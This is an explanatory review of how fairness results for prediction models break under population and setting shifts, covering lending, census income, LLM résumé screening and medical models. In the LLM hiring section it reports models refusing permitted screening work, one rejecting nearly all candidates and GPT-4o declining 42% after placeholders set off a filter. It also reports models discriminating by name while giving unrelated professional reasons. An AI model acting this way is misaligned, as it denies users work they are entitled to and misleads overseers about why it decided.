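The false positive share is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people in the group. It equals (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate and FPR is its false positive rate, so it also depends on the base rate. For example, if 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the test data have the outcome, and the model's false positive rates are 30% for A and 20% for B, the false positive share is 12% in both groups.

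| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive share in the test data | 0.4 × 30% = 12% | 0.6 × 20% = 12% | 0 |
| False positive share when both base rates are 10% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 9 points |

The model passes before launch because a smaller share of group A could be wrongly flagged, which exactly offsets the model's higher false positive rate for A. As base rates fall towards zero, almost everyone in both groups could be wrongly flagged, so the gap between the groups in the share wrongly flagged approaches the ten-point gap in false positive rates.

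The same test would have rejected a better model, one that wrongly flags 20% of the people without the outcome in each group. In the test data, where the base rates are 60% and 40%, this model wrongly flags 8% of everyone in the first group and 12% of everyone in the second, so it fails. When both base rates are 10%, it wrongly flags 18% of everyone in each group.

Base rates can fall this steeply without any change in the world. Parikh and colleagues note that developers often add or remove cases with a given outcome when they prepare test data. A fraud model tested on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest files will meet a far lower base rate in use. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, on tuberculosis testing, points out that whatever a test's error rates are, prevalence determines how many healthy people doctors treat needlessly. An equal false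 positive share should therefore be read alongside the base rates.

### Where the reassurance about equalized odds runs out

Equalized odds still held in the hospital example because A's sick patients resembled its earlier sick patients, and its healthy patients resembled its earlier healthy ones. When the share of an unnamed subgroup changes, people in a group usually no longer resemble the earlier members who had the same outcome. In the age example, the people in A who would repay were older than before, which changed their features and raised their false positive rate.

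In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) analyse the general case, in which a factor not specified in the fairness test becomes more or less common. They distinguish this from a harder case, in which the factor never occurred in the test data, such as when a second hospital uses imaging equipment that the first did not have. Reweighting the old results cannot predict the fairness gap in that case.

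They also prove that a model stays fair if its error rates match across the named groups at every value of the factor. As with the age bands, this guarantee fails if the factor becomes more common in only one group. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10% of younger repayers and 30% of older repayers in both A and B. If 80% of A's repayers are older but only half of B's are, the false positive rate is 26% in A and 20% in B.

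The factor may be the severity of the outcome. Suppose the hospital's model catches 90% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, and half of the sick patients in each group have severe cases, so the true positive rate is 80% in both. A screening campaign in group A then finds many mild cases that doctors used to miss. A's recorded base rate goes up, but if only a quarter of its known cases are now severe, the model's true positive rate there falls to 75%.

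This weakens the invariance result in practice, because many changes that raise a recorded base rate also change who is in the sick group. Parikh and colleagues suggest that updated diagnostic criteria could cause a pure base-rate change, but new criteria change which patients count as sick, and the patients they add are unlikely to resemble those already diagnosed.

Medical tests offer some evidence on how often error rates change with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found a significant association between prevalence and a test's error rates. In the pooled analysis, the false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point of prevalence. At that pace, the 20-point rise in group A would add two to ten points to its false positive rate, enough to exceed many tolerances.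 These figures compare studies of different populations, so the effect may be larger or smaller when one population changes over time. The same article describes an exercise test for heart disease whose ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. The result of a fairness test on such a model would depend on the blood pressures of the people in the sample.

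### Conditions for each gap to stay the same

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) collects the conditions under which fairness results carry over to a new population. It draws largely on *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021). In these conditions, V stands for the features the model uses, A for the group, Y for the outcome, and S for whether a person belongs to the test or the deployment population.

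- The demographic parity gap stays the same if V is independent of S given A. Each group must have the same mix of features in both populations.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if V is independent of S given A and Y. This requires the same mix of features among the members of each group who have the outcome, and among those who do not.
- The error rate for people with given features stays the same if Y is independent of S given V, meaning that such people have the outcome equally often in both populations. The overall error rate can still change, because some features may become more common.

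These conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Features can change in ways that move nobody across the threshold.

The hospital meets the second condition but fails the first. In lending, the reverse can easily happen. Suppose 30% of applicants in each group have weak credit files and the model flags exactly those applicants. Half of them default, as do 10% of the others. Now suppose group A changes while group B stays the same. Either weak files become riskier, so that 80% of A's applicants with weak files default, or they become more common, so that half of A's applicants have one.

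| | Both groups at the test | A, if weak files become riskier | A, if weak files become more common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| Flag rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 77% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 9% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The base rate in A rises to about 30% in both cases. When weak files become riskier, demographic parity survives and equalized odds fails, the opposite of what happened in the hospital. The same happens if those applicants are no riskier but the lender starts to record more of them as defaulters. When weak files become more common, only predictive parity survives, because every flagged applicant in this example is equally likely to default. If the model flagged people at many levels of risk, the mix of risks among them would probably change too, and so would the predictive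 value. A rise in the base rate is therefore not enough to determine which fairness results are out of date.

These cases differ in what causes what. A disease produces symptoms, so more disease can mean more patients with the usual symptoms. Debts and low income lead to default, so a rise in defaults often means that the same debts have become riskier or that more people have them. Asiaee and Aryan list credit and reoffending among the fields where their assumption might apply, but both are less convincing examples than diagnosis.

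Schrouff and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram that has arrows between the group, the features and the outcome. They add an arrow from S to each variable whose distribution, given its causes, differs between the populations. The missing arrows show a tester which of the conditions hold. They use statistical tests to check for each arrow in a sample of data from the new site. In both medical applications they examined (described in a later section), several parts of the data had changed at once.

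One remedy, from Singh and colleagues, is to build the model only from features that meet the relevant condition. Schrouff and colleagues say this cannot work when the population change affects the outcome directly, and that a change with several parts may leave no usable features. They also advise against using their own tests as a certificate, since the tests can easily miss a real change in a small sample.

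### How far a gap can grow

Where no condition guarantees that a gap will stay the same, a tester can still ask how bad it could get. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* derives worst-case limits from an assumption about how far each group can change. When base rates change and the people with each outcome look the same as before, the limit for two groups is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

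where B₁ and B₂ are the largest changes in the two base rates. If the hospital expects A's base rate to move by at most 20 points and B's to stay put, the limit is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, exactly the gap that opened. If either base rate could move by 20 points, the limit is 24 points. The gap reaches that only when the base rates move in opposite directions, for example to 50% in A and 10% in B. If both rise to 50%, there is no gap at all, and the bound is much too pessimistic.

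The bound is tighter for worse models. A better model that flagged 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy patients could develop an 18-point gap from the same 20-point change in A, because its flag rate follows the base rate more closely.

A second bound covers the case where features change but people with given features have the outcome as often as before. For each group it adds

√(f × (1 − f) × variance of w)

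to the old parity gap. Here f is the group's flag rate in the test, and w is how many times more common a person's features are in deployment than in the test data. In the loan example, weak files in A go from 30% to 50% of applicants, so w is 1.67 for weak files and 0.71 for the rest, and its variance is 0.19. The bound is √(0.21 × 0.19), or 20 points, and A's flag rate did rise by 20 points. The bound is exact here because the model flags precisely the files that became more common. A change of the same size in features unrelated to the flags would give the same bound and open no gap.

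The paper compares these bounds with the behaviour of income models on about 1.6 million US census records, with women and men as the groups. Changes within a state between 2014 and 2018 looked mostly like base-rate changes, and for these the bound was higher than the real increase in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like changes in features, and for these the bound was useful for only some thresholds. The bounds also cannot simply be added together when both kinds of change occur, as they usually do in the medical cases above.

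*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) computes the worst fairness gap over all populations within a chosen distance of the test data. The distance measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. It is infinite if anyone would have to change group or outcome, so every population considered has the same group shares and base rates as the test data. The certificate can cover a new camera or a somewhat different mix of patients among the sick, if the chosen distance is large enough. It doesn't cover the base-rate change that broke demographic parity in the hospital, although a buyer who read only that the model was certified under "distribution shift" might assume it does.

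All of these guarantees depend on a judgement about what kind of change will come and how large it will be, which the test data cannot provide. The table below lists the kinds of change, assuming the model and threshold stay fixed. "Can fail" means that a criterion may still hold if the changes in the two groups happen to cancel out.

| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Equal false positive shares |
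| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the sizes of the named groups | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates, while people with each outcome look the same as before | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Features, while people with given features have the outcome as often as before | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail, unless all flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome | Can fail |
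| How often people with given features have the outcome, in reality or on record, while features stay the same | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| The share of an unnamed subgroup within a named group | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

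## Experiments that change the population or setting on purpose

The table at the end of the last section lists the fairness gaps that can open when a population changes. Researchers run controlled experiments to find out whether these gaps do open in models trained on real records. They train a model, check that it meets a fairness criterion, change one thing about the people or the task, and measure the gap again. Because they keep the model the same and choose the change themselves, they know what caused any new gap. In a live system, the applicants, the economy and the way staff record outcomes may all change in the same year, so a growing gap could come from any of them.

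The drawback is that the experimenter also picks the size of the change. If a fairness gap appears when the share of older applicants rises from half to four-fifths, a lender learns that such a change would do harm, but not how likely that change is.

### Fairness on one attribute, a shift in another

The experiment closest to the pensioner example comes from *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, by Giguere, Metevier and colleagues. They used two data sets. UCI Adult contains US census records from 1994, which are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other links students' entrance exams at a Brazilian university to how well they did afterwards. In both, the researchers judged fairness on one protected attribute and created a demographic shift in another. They ran 25 trials per setting and counted how often each training method produced a model that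 broke the fairness criterion before the shift and how often after it.

The count before the shift separates two kinds of failure among the existing methods. Some methods already produced unfair models on the original population, so their later failures are not evidence about demographic shift. Others met the criterion at first and violated it once the population shares changed, and only these are examples of a pass turning into a failure. Models trained with the researchers' own algorithm, Shifty, still met the criterion after the shift.

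Exact failure rates are hard to give because the original paper shows its results only in figures. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiments for *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, found precise comparison difficult for the same reason. Twenty-five trials are enough to expose a method that fails often, but not to confirm a guarantee of 95% reliability, because a method that never fails in 25 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 11% (at 95% confidence). The case for Shifty therefore depends mainly on its mathematical proof and the assumptions behind it.

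### How Shifty works

Shifty tests a model against the population it will meet, using only data from the population it has already seen.

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to search for a candidate, meaning an accurate model that looks likely to pass the fairness test.
3. It reweights the other part so that each group has the share expected after launch. A developer who does not know the future shares can give a range for each group instead, and Shifty then looks for the worst case within those ranges.
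4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the fairness gap in the reweighted data. At 95% confidence, the true gap lies above this bound at most 5% of the time.
5. If the bound is within the tolerance, Shifty returns the candidate. If not, it returns no model and reports "no solution found".

The split is necessary because a model can look fair by luck on the records that were used to choose it.

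Take groups A and B from the earlier example, where the model wrongly flagged 10% of A's younger repayers, 30% of A's older repayers and 20% of B's repayers at any age. Suppose the lender wants A's false positive rate to be at most two points above B's. Half of the repayers in each group's test data are older, and the lender expects 80% after launch. Each record gets a weight equal to its age band's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for older people and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for younger ones. A's reweighted false positive rate is

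0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 30% = 26%

B's is still 20%, so the gap is six points and Shifty rejects the model before launch.

Suppose Shifty finds another candidate that wrongly flags 18% of A's younger repayers and 22% of A's older ones, and treats B as before. Its reweighted gap is 1.2 points, which is inside the tolerance, but the test also has to allow for chance. If the second part of the data has 1,000 repayers from each age band in each group, the upper bound on the gap is about 3.7 points, so Shifty returns nothing. With 10,000 in each, the bound falls to just under two points, so Shifty returns the model.

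If the lender knows only that the older share will be between 40% and 80%, the worst case for this candidate is 80%, and the answer is the same. If the lender allows any share at all, the worst case is a population made up entirely of older people. The gap there is exactly two points, so the upper bound stays above two points no matter how much data the lender collects. A wide range rules out models that would have been fair in any population the lender was likely to encounter.

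Shifty guarantees at most a 5% chance (or whatever rate the developer sets) of returning a model that breaks the fairness criterion in deployment. An algorithm that never returned a model would also meet this guarantee, because returning no model doesn't count as a failure.

### Where the guarantee stops

Reweighting can make the older applicants in the lender's records count for more, but it does not change their features. If the women who come through the pensioners' association have thinner credit files than the older women in those records, the model may wrongly flag 40% of them instead of 30%, and the reweighted test will not show it. The proof covers only a demographic shift, not a change in base rates or features within an age band.

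The future shares also have to fall within the range the developer allowed, and the data have to record the attribute that shifts. A lender that reweights by age has no protection if the share of applicants who are self-employed changes. If a very small group grows, say from 1% to 20% of the population, each of its records gets a weight of 20, so a few unusual people can dominate the estimate and the confidence bound becomes very wide.

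Any fault in the sample also carries over into Shifty's results. In the case Kallus and Zhou studied, the lender's records covered only the people whom loan officers had approved. Reweighting those records by age would correct the age mix of approved applicants but would still leave out the applicants who were rejected.

### What the guarantee costs

Two teams have published attempts to reproduce the results. Buchner and colleagues found that Shifty reliably guaranteed fairness after a shift, but they could not verify the claim that, with enough data, it does so without losing accuracy. One reason is that the original experiments used different classifiers and optimisation methods for Shifty and for its competitors, so those choices might explain a difference in accuracy. Buchner and colleagues needed 80 hours to run the original experiments.

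In *A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, the second team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), added a new data set and a different classifier. According to the summary published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model. They put the loss of accuracy at 3% compared with other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that more training data ensures that Shifty returns a solution. The worked example suggests one reason: extra data narrows the margin for chance, but that helps only if the candidate's true worst-case gap is already within the tolerance.

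Later comparisons found much larger losses of accuracy. On UCI Adult, Taturyan and colleagues found that Shifty was up to 30 percentage points less accurate than a model trained with no fairness constraint. On the COMPAS data, its accuracy stayed close to 50%, about what a coin flip would achieve. At some tolerances, up to five of the ten runs on these data sets returned no model, and the researchers left those runs out of the averages.

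Shifty's loss of accuracy in the earlier comparison is probably partly due to running it without knowing the future population shares. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) gave Shifty the exact test distribution, and its accuracy on COMPAS was about 65%. Even then, the paper's own method was fairer, with similar or higher accuracy. The paper attributes the difference to Shifty selecting among models trained on the original data, whereas the paper's method changes the training data first. The two comparisons differ in other ways too, so nobody has isolated how much of the accuracy loss comes from not knowing the shift. Both found that Shifty reduces unfairness, but they differ on how useful the resulting model is.

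Some of the evidence on both sides also comes from UCI Adult, a peculiar data set that more than 300 papers on fairness had used by 2021. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced its origins in *Retiring Adult*. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile nationally, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be accurate for Black people and women by predicting an income below $50,000 for nearly all of them. Although models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, a standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

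Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the original incomes and moved the income cutoff between $6,000 and about $70,000. The size of the fairness gaps changed a great deal, and so did the accuracy lost by removing them. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A fairness method that loses little accuracy on UCI Adult may therefore lose much more on the same people with a different cutoff.

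### From one state to another, and from one year to the next

Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks to replace UCI Adult, using data from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Each task has separate data for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers can therefore train a model on one real population and test it on another, instead of reweighting one population to imitate another. They still know which populations they are comparing, but they no longer control which features differ between them.

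In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model on data from one state to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then tested it in the other 49. They measured accuracy and the demographic parity gap by race. They repeated the test after setting a separate threshold for each racial group so that the model met demographic parity in the state where it was trained. Both accuracy and the gap varied substantially between states, and either could rise or fall. The adjusted model often failed to meet demographic parity in other states.

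The paper shows the results of these transfers only in plots, but Taturyan and colleagues report numbers for transfers from California to 11 other states, using the same income data. Their training data covered 80,000 Californians, and the other states were between 68% and 95% white. All the fairness methods had a tolerance of one percentage point. The results below are averages over the 11 states.

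| Training method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 points |
| Demographic parity required during training | 76.0% | 7.9 points |
| Predictions adjusted after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 76.4% | 5.2 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points |

The model trained in California to keep its gap within one point had a gap of nearly eight points in the other states. That was still about a third smaller than the unconstrained model's gap, without losing accuracy, so the fairness training partly carried over. With equal opportunity as the criterion, the gaps were 3.6 points with the constraint and 8.1 without it. On average, these methods reduced unfairness in new states, but they did not keep the gap within the tolerance set in California.

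Shifty was the only method to keep within one point, even though the states differ in more than their racial make-up and so break its assumptions. It seems to have done this by predicting a low income for almost everyone. Nationally, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 63.1% of the time on this task, as Ding and colleagues report, and Shifty was right 65.1% of the time. The target for the share of people predicted to have a high income was the unconstrained model's average prediction in California, and in one of the states Shifty's share was 40 points away from it. At that accuracy, the share was almost certainly close to zero. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no parity gap in any population, but it is useless for screening.

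Methods for improving fairness also work better in some states than in others, even when developers train and test them in the same state. Ding and colleagues found that one method, which learns a new representation of the data before training, reduced the parity gap by about ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. Results from one state are therefore a poor guide to how the same method would work in another.

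They also compared adjusting one national model with adjusting a separate model for each state. Both approaches cut the national gap in demographic parity from about 17 points to nearly zero. The separate models were slightly more accurate (80.2% against 79.2%). The single model's national gap was 0.3 points, but this is an average, like those in the age example, so individual states could still have large gaps in opposite directions.

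Changing the year had less effect than changing the place. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap remained essentially constant, both for the ordinary model and for versions adjusted to reduce the gap, so a model that met demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018.

Ding and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and leave the cause open. One likely explanation is that the national mix of ages, occupations and education changes little in four years, so a fixed model's predictions and parity gap stay much the same. Unlike the parity gap, accuracy also depends on what people actually earn, and as wages rise, more people with the same job and education pass a fixed cutoff of $50,000. States differ in all of these features at once. This explanation would not show why error-rate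 gaps should be equally steady, although they describe fairness criteria in general as more stable over time than accuracy.

A national average can also hide changes in individual states. Between 2014 and 2018, some of the single-state income models in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* became less accurate and less fair, as measured by demographic parity. Ding and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that a model used in one state will remain fair for four years. It is even weaker evidence for longer periods, or for a system whose own decisions affect who applies.

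Training on newer data does not necessarily close the gap between groups either. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 million records from 2018, its true positive rate was 14.8 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people. In a model trained on about 50,000 records from 1994, the difference was 11.5 points. The comparison does not measure a trend, because the surveys and the real value of the $50,000 income threshold differ between those years, but the gap was no smaller with about 30 times as many records.

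### The same applicants with a different prompt

Employers now use large language models, which generate text from written instructions called prompts, to screen job applications. An employer can write "do not discriminate" into the prompt. Researchers test whether this works by giving the model the same résumé under different names, such as one common among Black Americans and one common among white Americans. Because the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference in interview rates must come from the names.

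Earlier studies had found that simple anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated such differences. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated those tests with résumés from information technology workers. They used four instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results. When these instructions were added to a bare prompt, all four openly available models they tested had racial differences of less than 2%.

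They then kept the anti-bias instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the difference for Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, rose from 2% to 11%. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial differences of 6% to 9%. Across all the experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, and by up to 15% with some individual instructions. Whenever a difference appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

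The researchers could not predict which details would matter. When they asked the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering, the difference under Meta's description disappeared. When they also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the difference returned. For this test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with an older version. A model that rejects nearly everyone passes a comparison of interview rates for the same poor reason as Shifty in the income experiment. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the differences, but the differences remained about as large after they deleted that language.

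These experiments changed the setting but kept the same résumés and names, so the population stayed the same. In the averaging formula, a demographic shift changes only the subgroups' shares, while a new prompt changes only their rates. In both cases, the tester held fixed something that varies in use. The lender tested only one age mix, and an employer might test only a bare prompt.

The employer's position is harder than the lender's. The lender could have calculated the gap at any age mix without running the model again, because its data already had separate rates for older and younger applicants. The employer can't use results from a bare prompt to work out what the model will do when the prompt includes Meta's careers page. It can find out only by running the test with the full prompt, and again whenever the prompt changes.

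Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name changed. None of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender. It gave ordinary professional reasons for accepting a candidate under one name and for rejecting the same candidate under the other.

They also tried to fix the problem inside the model by changing its activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They computed the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and treated the difference between them as the direction in which the model represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model screened résumés, they shifted every activation to the midpoint between the groups along these two directions, so that the model had less information about race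 or gender to use.

This reduced the differences to less than 2.5% in every case and usually to less than 1%, including under the company descriptions where the written instructions had failed. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, so the repair also worked in a setting different from the one used to develop it. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. However, the method requires access to a model's internal activations, which an employer using a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

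Karvonen and Marks caution that their prompts were still simpler than real hiring. Most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the experiments compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. Their results show that a pass on a bare prompt is unreliable, but do not measure the gap at any particular employer.

### A Japanese test with newer models

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in a Japanese setting. They took 60 real résumés from finance and healthcare, converted them to the standard Japanese format, and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for two roles each, such as finance manager and secretary, in response to prompts written entirely in Japanese.

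Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Four of the five models showed a significant preference in the ordinary condition, and Llama 3.3 70B did not. A difference this small would change many interview decisions only if many candidates were close to the cutoff, and the study did not measure how many were.

The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Overall, this made no meaningful difference. Relative to how much the scores varied, the preference for women shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o, a little less in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about half in DeepSeek-V3. In Llama it grew and became significant. An employer who had seen the instruction help in one model would have little reason to trust it in another.

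This experiment is best read as evidence that a written instruction may fail in another language and another hiring culture. It does not repeat the comparison that Karvonen and Marks made, because the researchers did not first show that the instruction worked on bare Japanese prompts and then add detail until it failed. The direction of the bias did carry over, despite the large advantage that men have in Japanese management.

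Removing the names worked much better and eliminated nearly all of the preference for women. But the copies of each résumé differed only in the name, so without it the models were reading the same document twice, whereas real applicants' résumés contain other clues. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, although a college might also signal prestige or region. Removing names would therefore probably reduce bias less for real applicants than it did in the Japanese experiment.

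Hoffstedde and colleagues used software that replaced each name with a placeholder marking it as private. The placeholders set off GPT-4o's content safety filter, and GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the candidates. A fairness test that compared only the scores GPT-4o returned would leave those candidates out.

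## Medical models tested at new sites and in later years

Hospital records let researchers test a model on a naturally occurring change in population. They train the model on patients from one hospital or one year and measure its fairness gaps on other patients from the same source. Then, without retraining it, they measure the gaps again on patients from another hospital or a later year. The new patients may be older or have different illnesses, and their doctors may use other equipment or record diagnoses differently. Because these differences occur together, a wider gap does not show which of them caused it.

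In all of these studies, the model scored patients whose treatment was already over. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the studies measure prediction errors, not harm to patients. They also don't measure any effect a model would have on who comes to the hospital or what staff write down.

### A skin model moved from the United States to Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, from photographs and basic patient details. They used 12,024 cases from a remote diagnosis service with 17 sites in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On 1,924 other US cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. A tester could reasonably have called the model fair based on that result. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference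 was 12.86 points. Both figures come from ten versions of the model, so a single unusual training run does not explain the change.

The researchers then tested which parts of the data had shifted between the two countries. The test relies on their causal diagram, in which age and sex affect which conditions people have, and age, sex and condition all affect what the photographs look like. A direct comparison of the countries would be misleading because the Colombian patients were older (a median age of 44, compared with 40) and skin conditions differ with age regardless of country.

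1. Compare age and sex directly, since nothing else in the diagram causes them.
2. Train a classifier to guess from a patient's age and sex which country the record comes from. Use its estimates to weight the records so that both countries have the same mix of ages and sexes.
3. Compare the weighted share of patients with each condition. Any difference that remains is one that age and sex do not explain.
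4. Do the same for the photographs, after weighting for age, sex and condition. Photographs contain too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers compared the outputs of a model trained to recognise the condition.

Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older patients in both countries, and older patients make up 20% of the US patients and 40% of the Colombian ones. Overall, the condition affects 7% of the US patients and 9% of the Colombian ones. Weighting the two age groups equally makes the share 10% in both countries. If the condition instead affected 25% of older Colombians, the weighted shares would be 10% and 15%, and the test would detect a shift in the conditions themselves.

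The researchers checked the method on random halves of the same data, where it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. It also detected a shift they had created by removing younger patients with one condition.

In the skin data, all three parts had shifted. The ages differed, although the sexes were well matched. Three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency by more than age and sex could explain. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US cases, while actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage, was more common in the Colombian cases. The photographs differed too. Older Colombian women with one type of benign growth had a median of five photographs per case, compared with three for those in the United States, though this comparison rests on 18 and 61 cases.

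So none of the conditions that would have kept the gap the same were met. If the model recognises some skin conditions better than others, a new mix of them could create an age gap by itself, much as the new age mix did for the lender. The test does not show how much each shift contributed to the 12.86 points.

It is also unclear whether a fairer model was possible in Colombia. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally perform better for some groups than for others, because the groups' data differ. Some groups have conditions that are harder to recognise.

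### An intensive-care model that favoured a different age group

In their other application, Schrouff and colleagues used data from one Boston hospital. With data on 17,641 patients from its general intensive-care units, they built a model that predicts from a patient's first 24 hours whether the stay will last more than three days. They then ran the model on 10,442 patients from the hospital's two cardiac units.

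The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both the general and the cardiac units, so a tester who looked only at its size would have seen no change. But the model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively accurate for them in the cardiac units. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

Here the test found shifts in only some parts of the data. The cardiac patients were older, and 65% were men, versus 50% in the general units. Their previous illnesses and treatments also differed by more than the other variables in the diagram explained. The test found no significant further change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in how often otherwise similar patients had long stays. This is weak evidence that those parts were stable, given the test's limits in small samples. The researchers think the reason for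 admission, which the model did not have, caused most of the differences.

They also tried to repair the model before moving it to the cardiac units, by adjusting its predictions to meet equalized odds across age groups in the general units. There, the adjustment cut the equalized odds gap to almost zero and the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. Adjusting for demographic parity did not help in the cardiac units either. A hospital that corrected this model on its general patients would have had a nearly perfect test result, but the corrected model would have been less fair to its heart patients than the original.

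### Chest X-rays at six sites

A single failed repair could be due to chance. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with 3,456 chest X-ray models trained on a Boston dataset. Each model looked for one of four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. They trained one model for every combination of these four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random seeds. They then tested the models on five other datasets.

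| Dataset | Images of patients aged 80 or over | Images with no abnormality | Images with a collapsed lung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 15.1% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 16.0% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH, Bethesda | 0.9% | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 0.9% | Not recorded | 28.4% |
| PadChest, Alicante | 22.6% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr, Hanoi | 5.1% | 41.2% | 0.7% |

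Some of these differences probably reflect how people assembled the datasets. SIIM comes from a competition on finding collapsed lungs, which would explain why they are six times as common there as in the other Bethesda dataset. Moving a model between these datasets is therefore a harsher test than moving it between two ordinary hospitals.

The researchers measured how often the models missed illness in each group. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 20 points for an enlarged heart, and age gaps on other tasks reached 30 points. Methods designed to reduce unfairness closed the gap for an enlarged heart in Boston while keeping overall performance about the same. But on the task of recognising healthy X-rays, models with more equal error rates tended to predict risk accurately for one group and inaccurately for another, as one would expect from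 the impossibility result of Kleinberg and colleagues.

What the researchers call a demographic shortcut partly explains the original gaps. A model can estimate a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. If older patients in the training data have enlarged hearts more often, the model can raise its estimate for anyone whose chest looks old. This improves its average accuracy but causes it to miss enlarged hearts in younger patients. At a hospital where the relationship between age and enlarged hearts is different, the same shortcut produces different errors.

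To measure how much demographic information a model encoded, the researchers froze its internal representation of each image and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from it. Models whose representations allowed more accurate predictions had larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples they highlight. This suggests that the models used demographic information as a shortcut but does not prove it, because a model may encode that information without using it.

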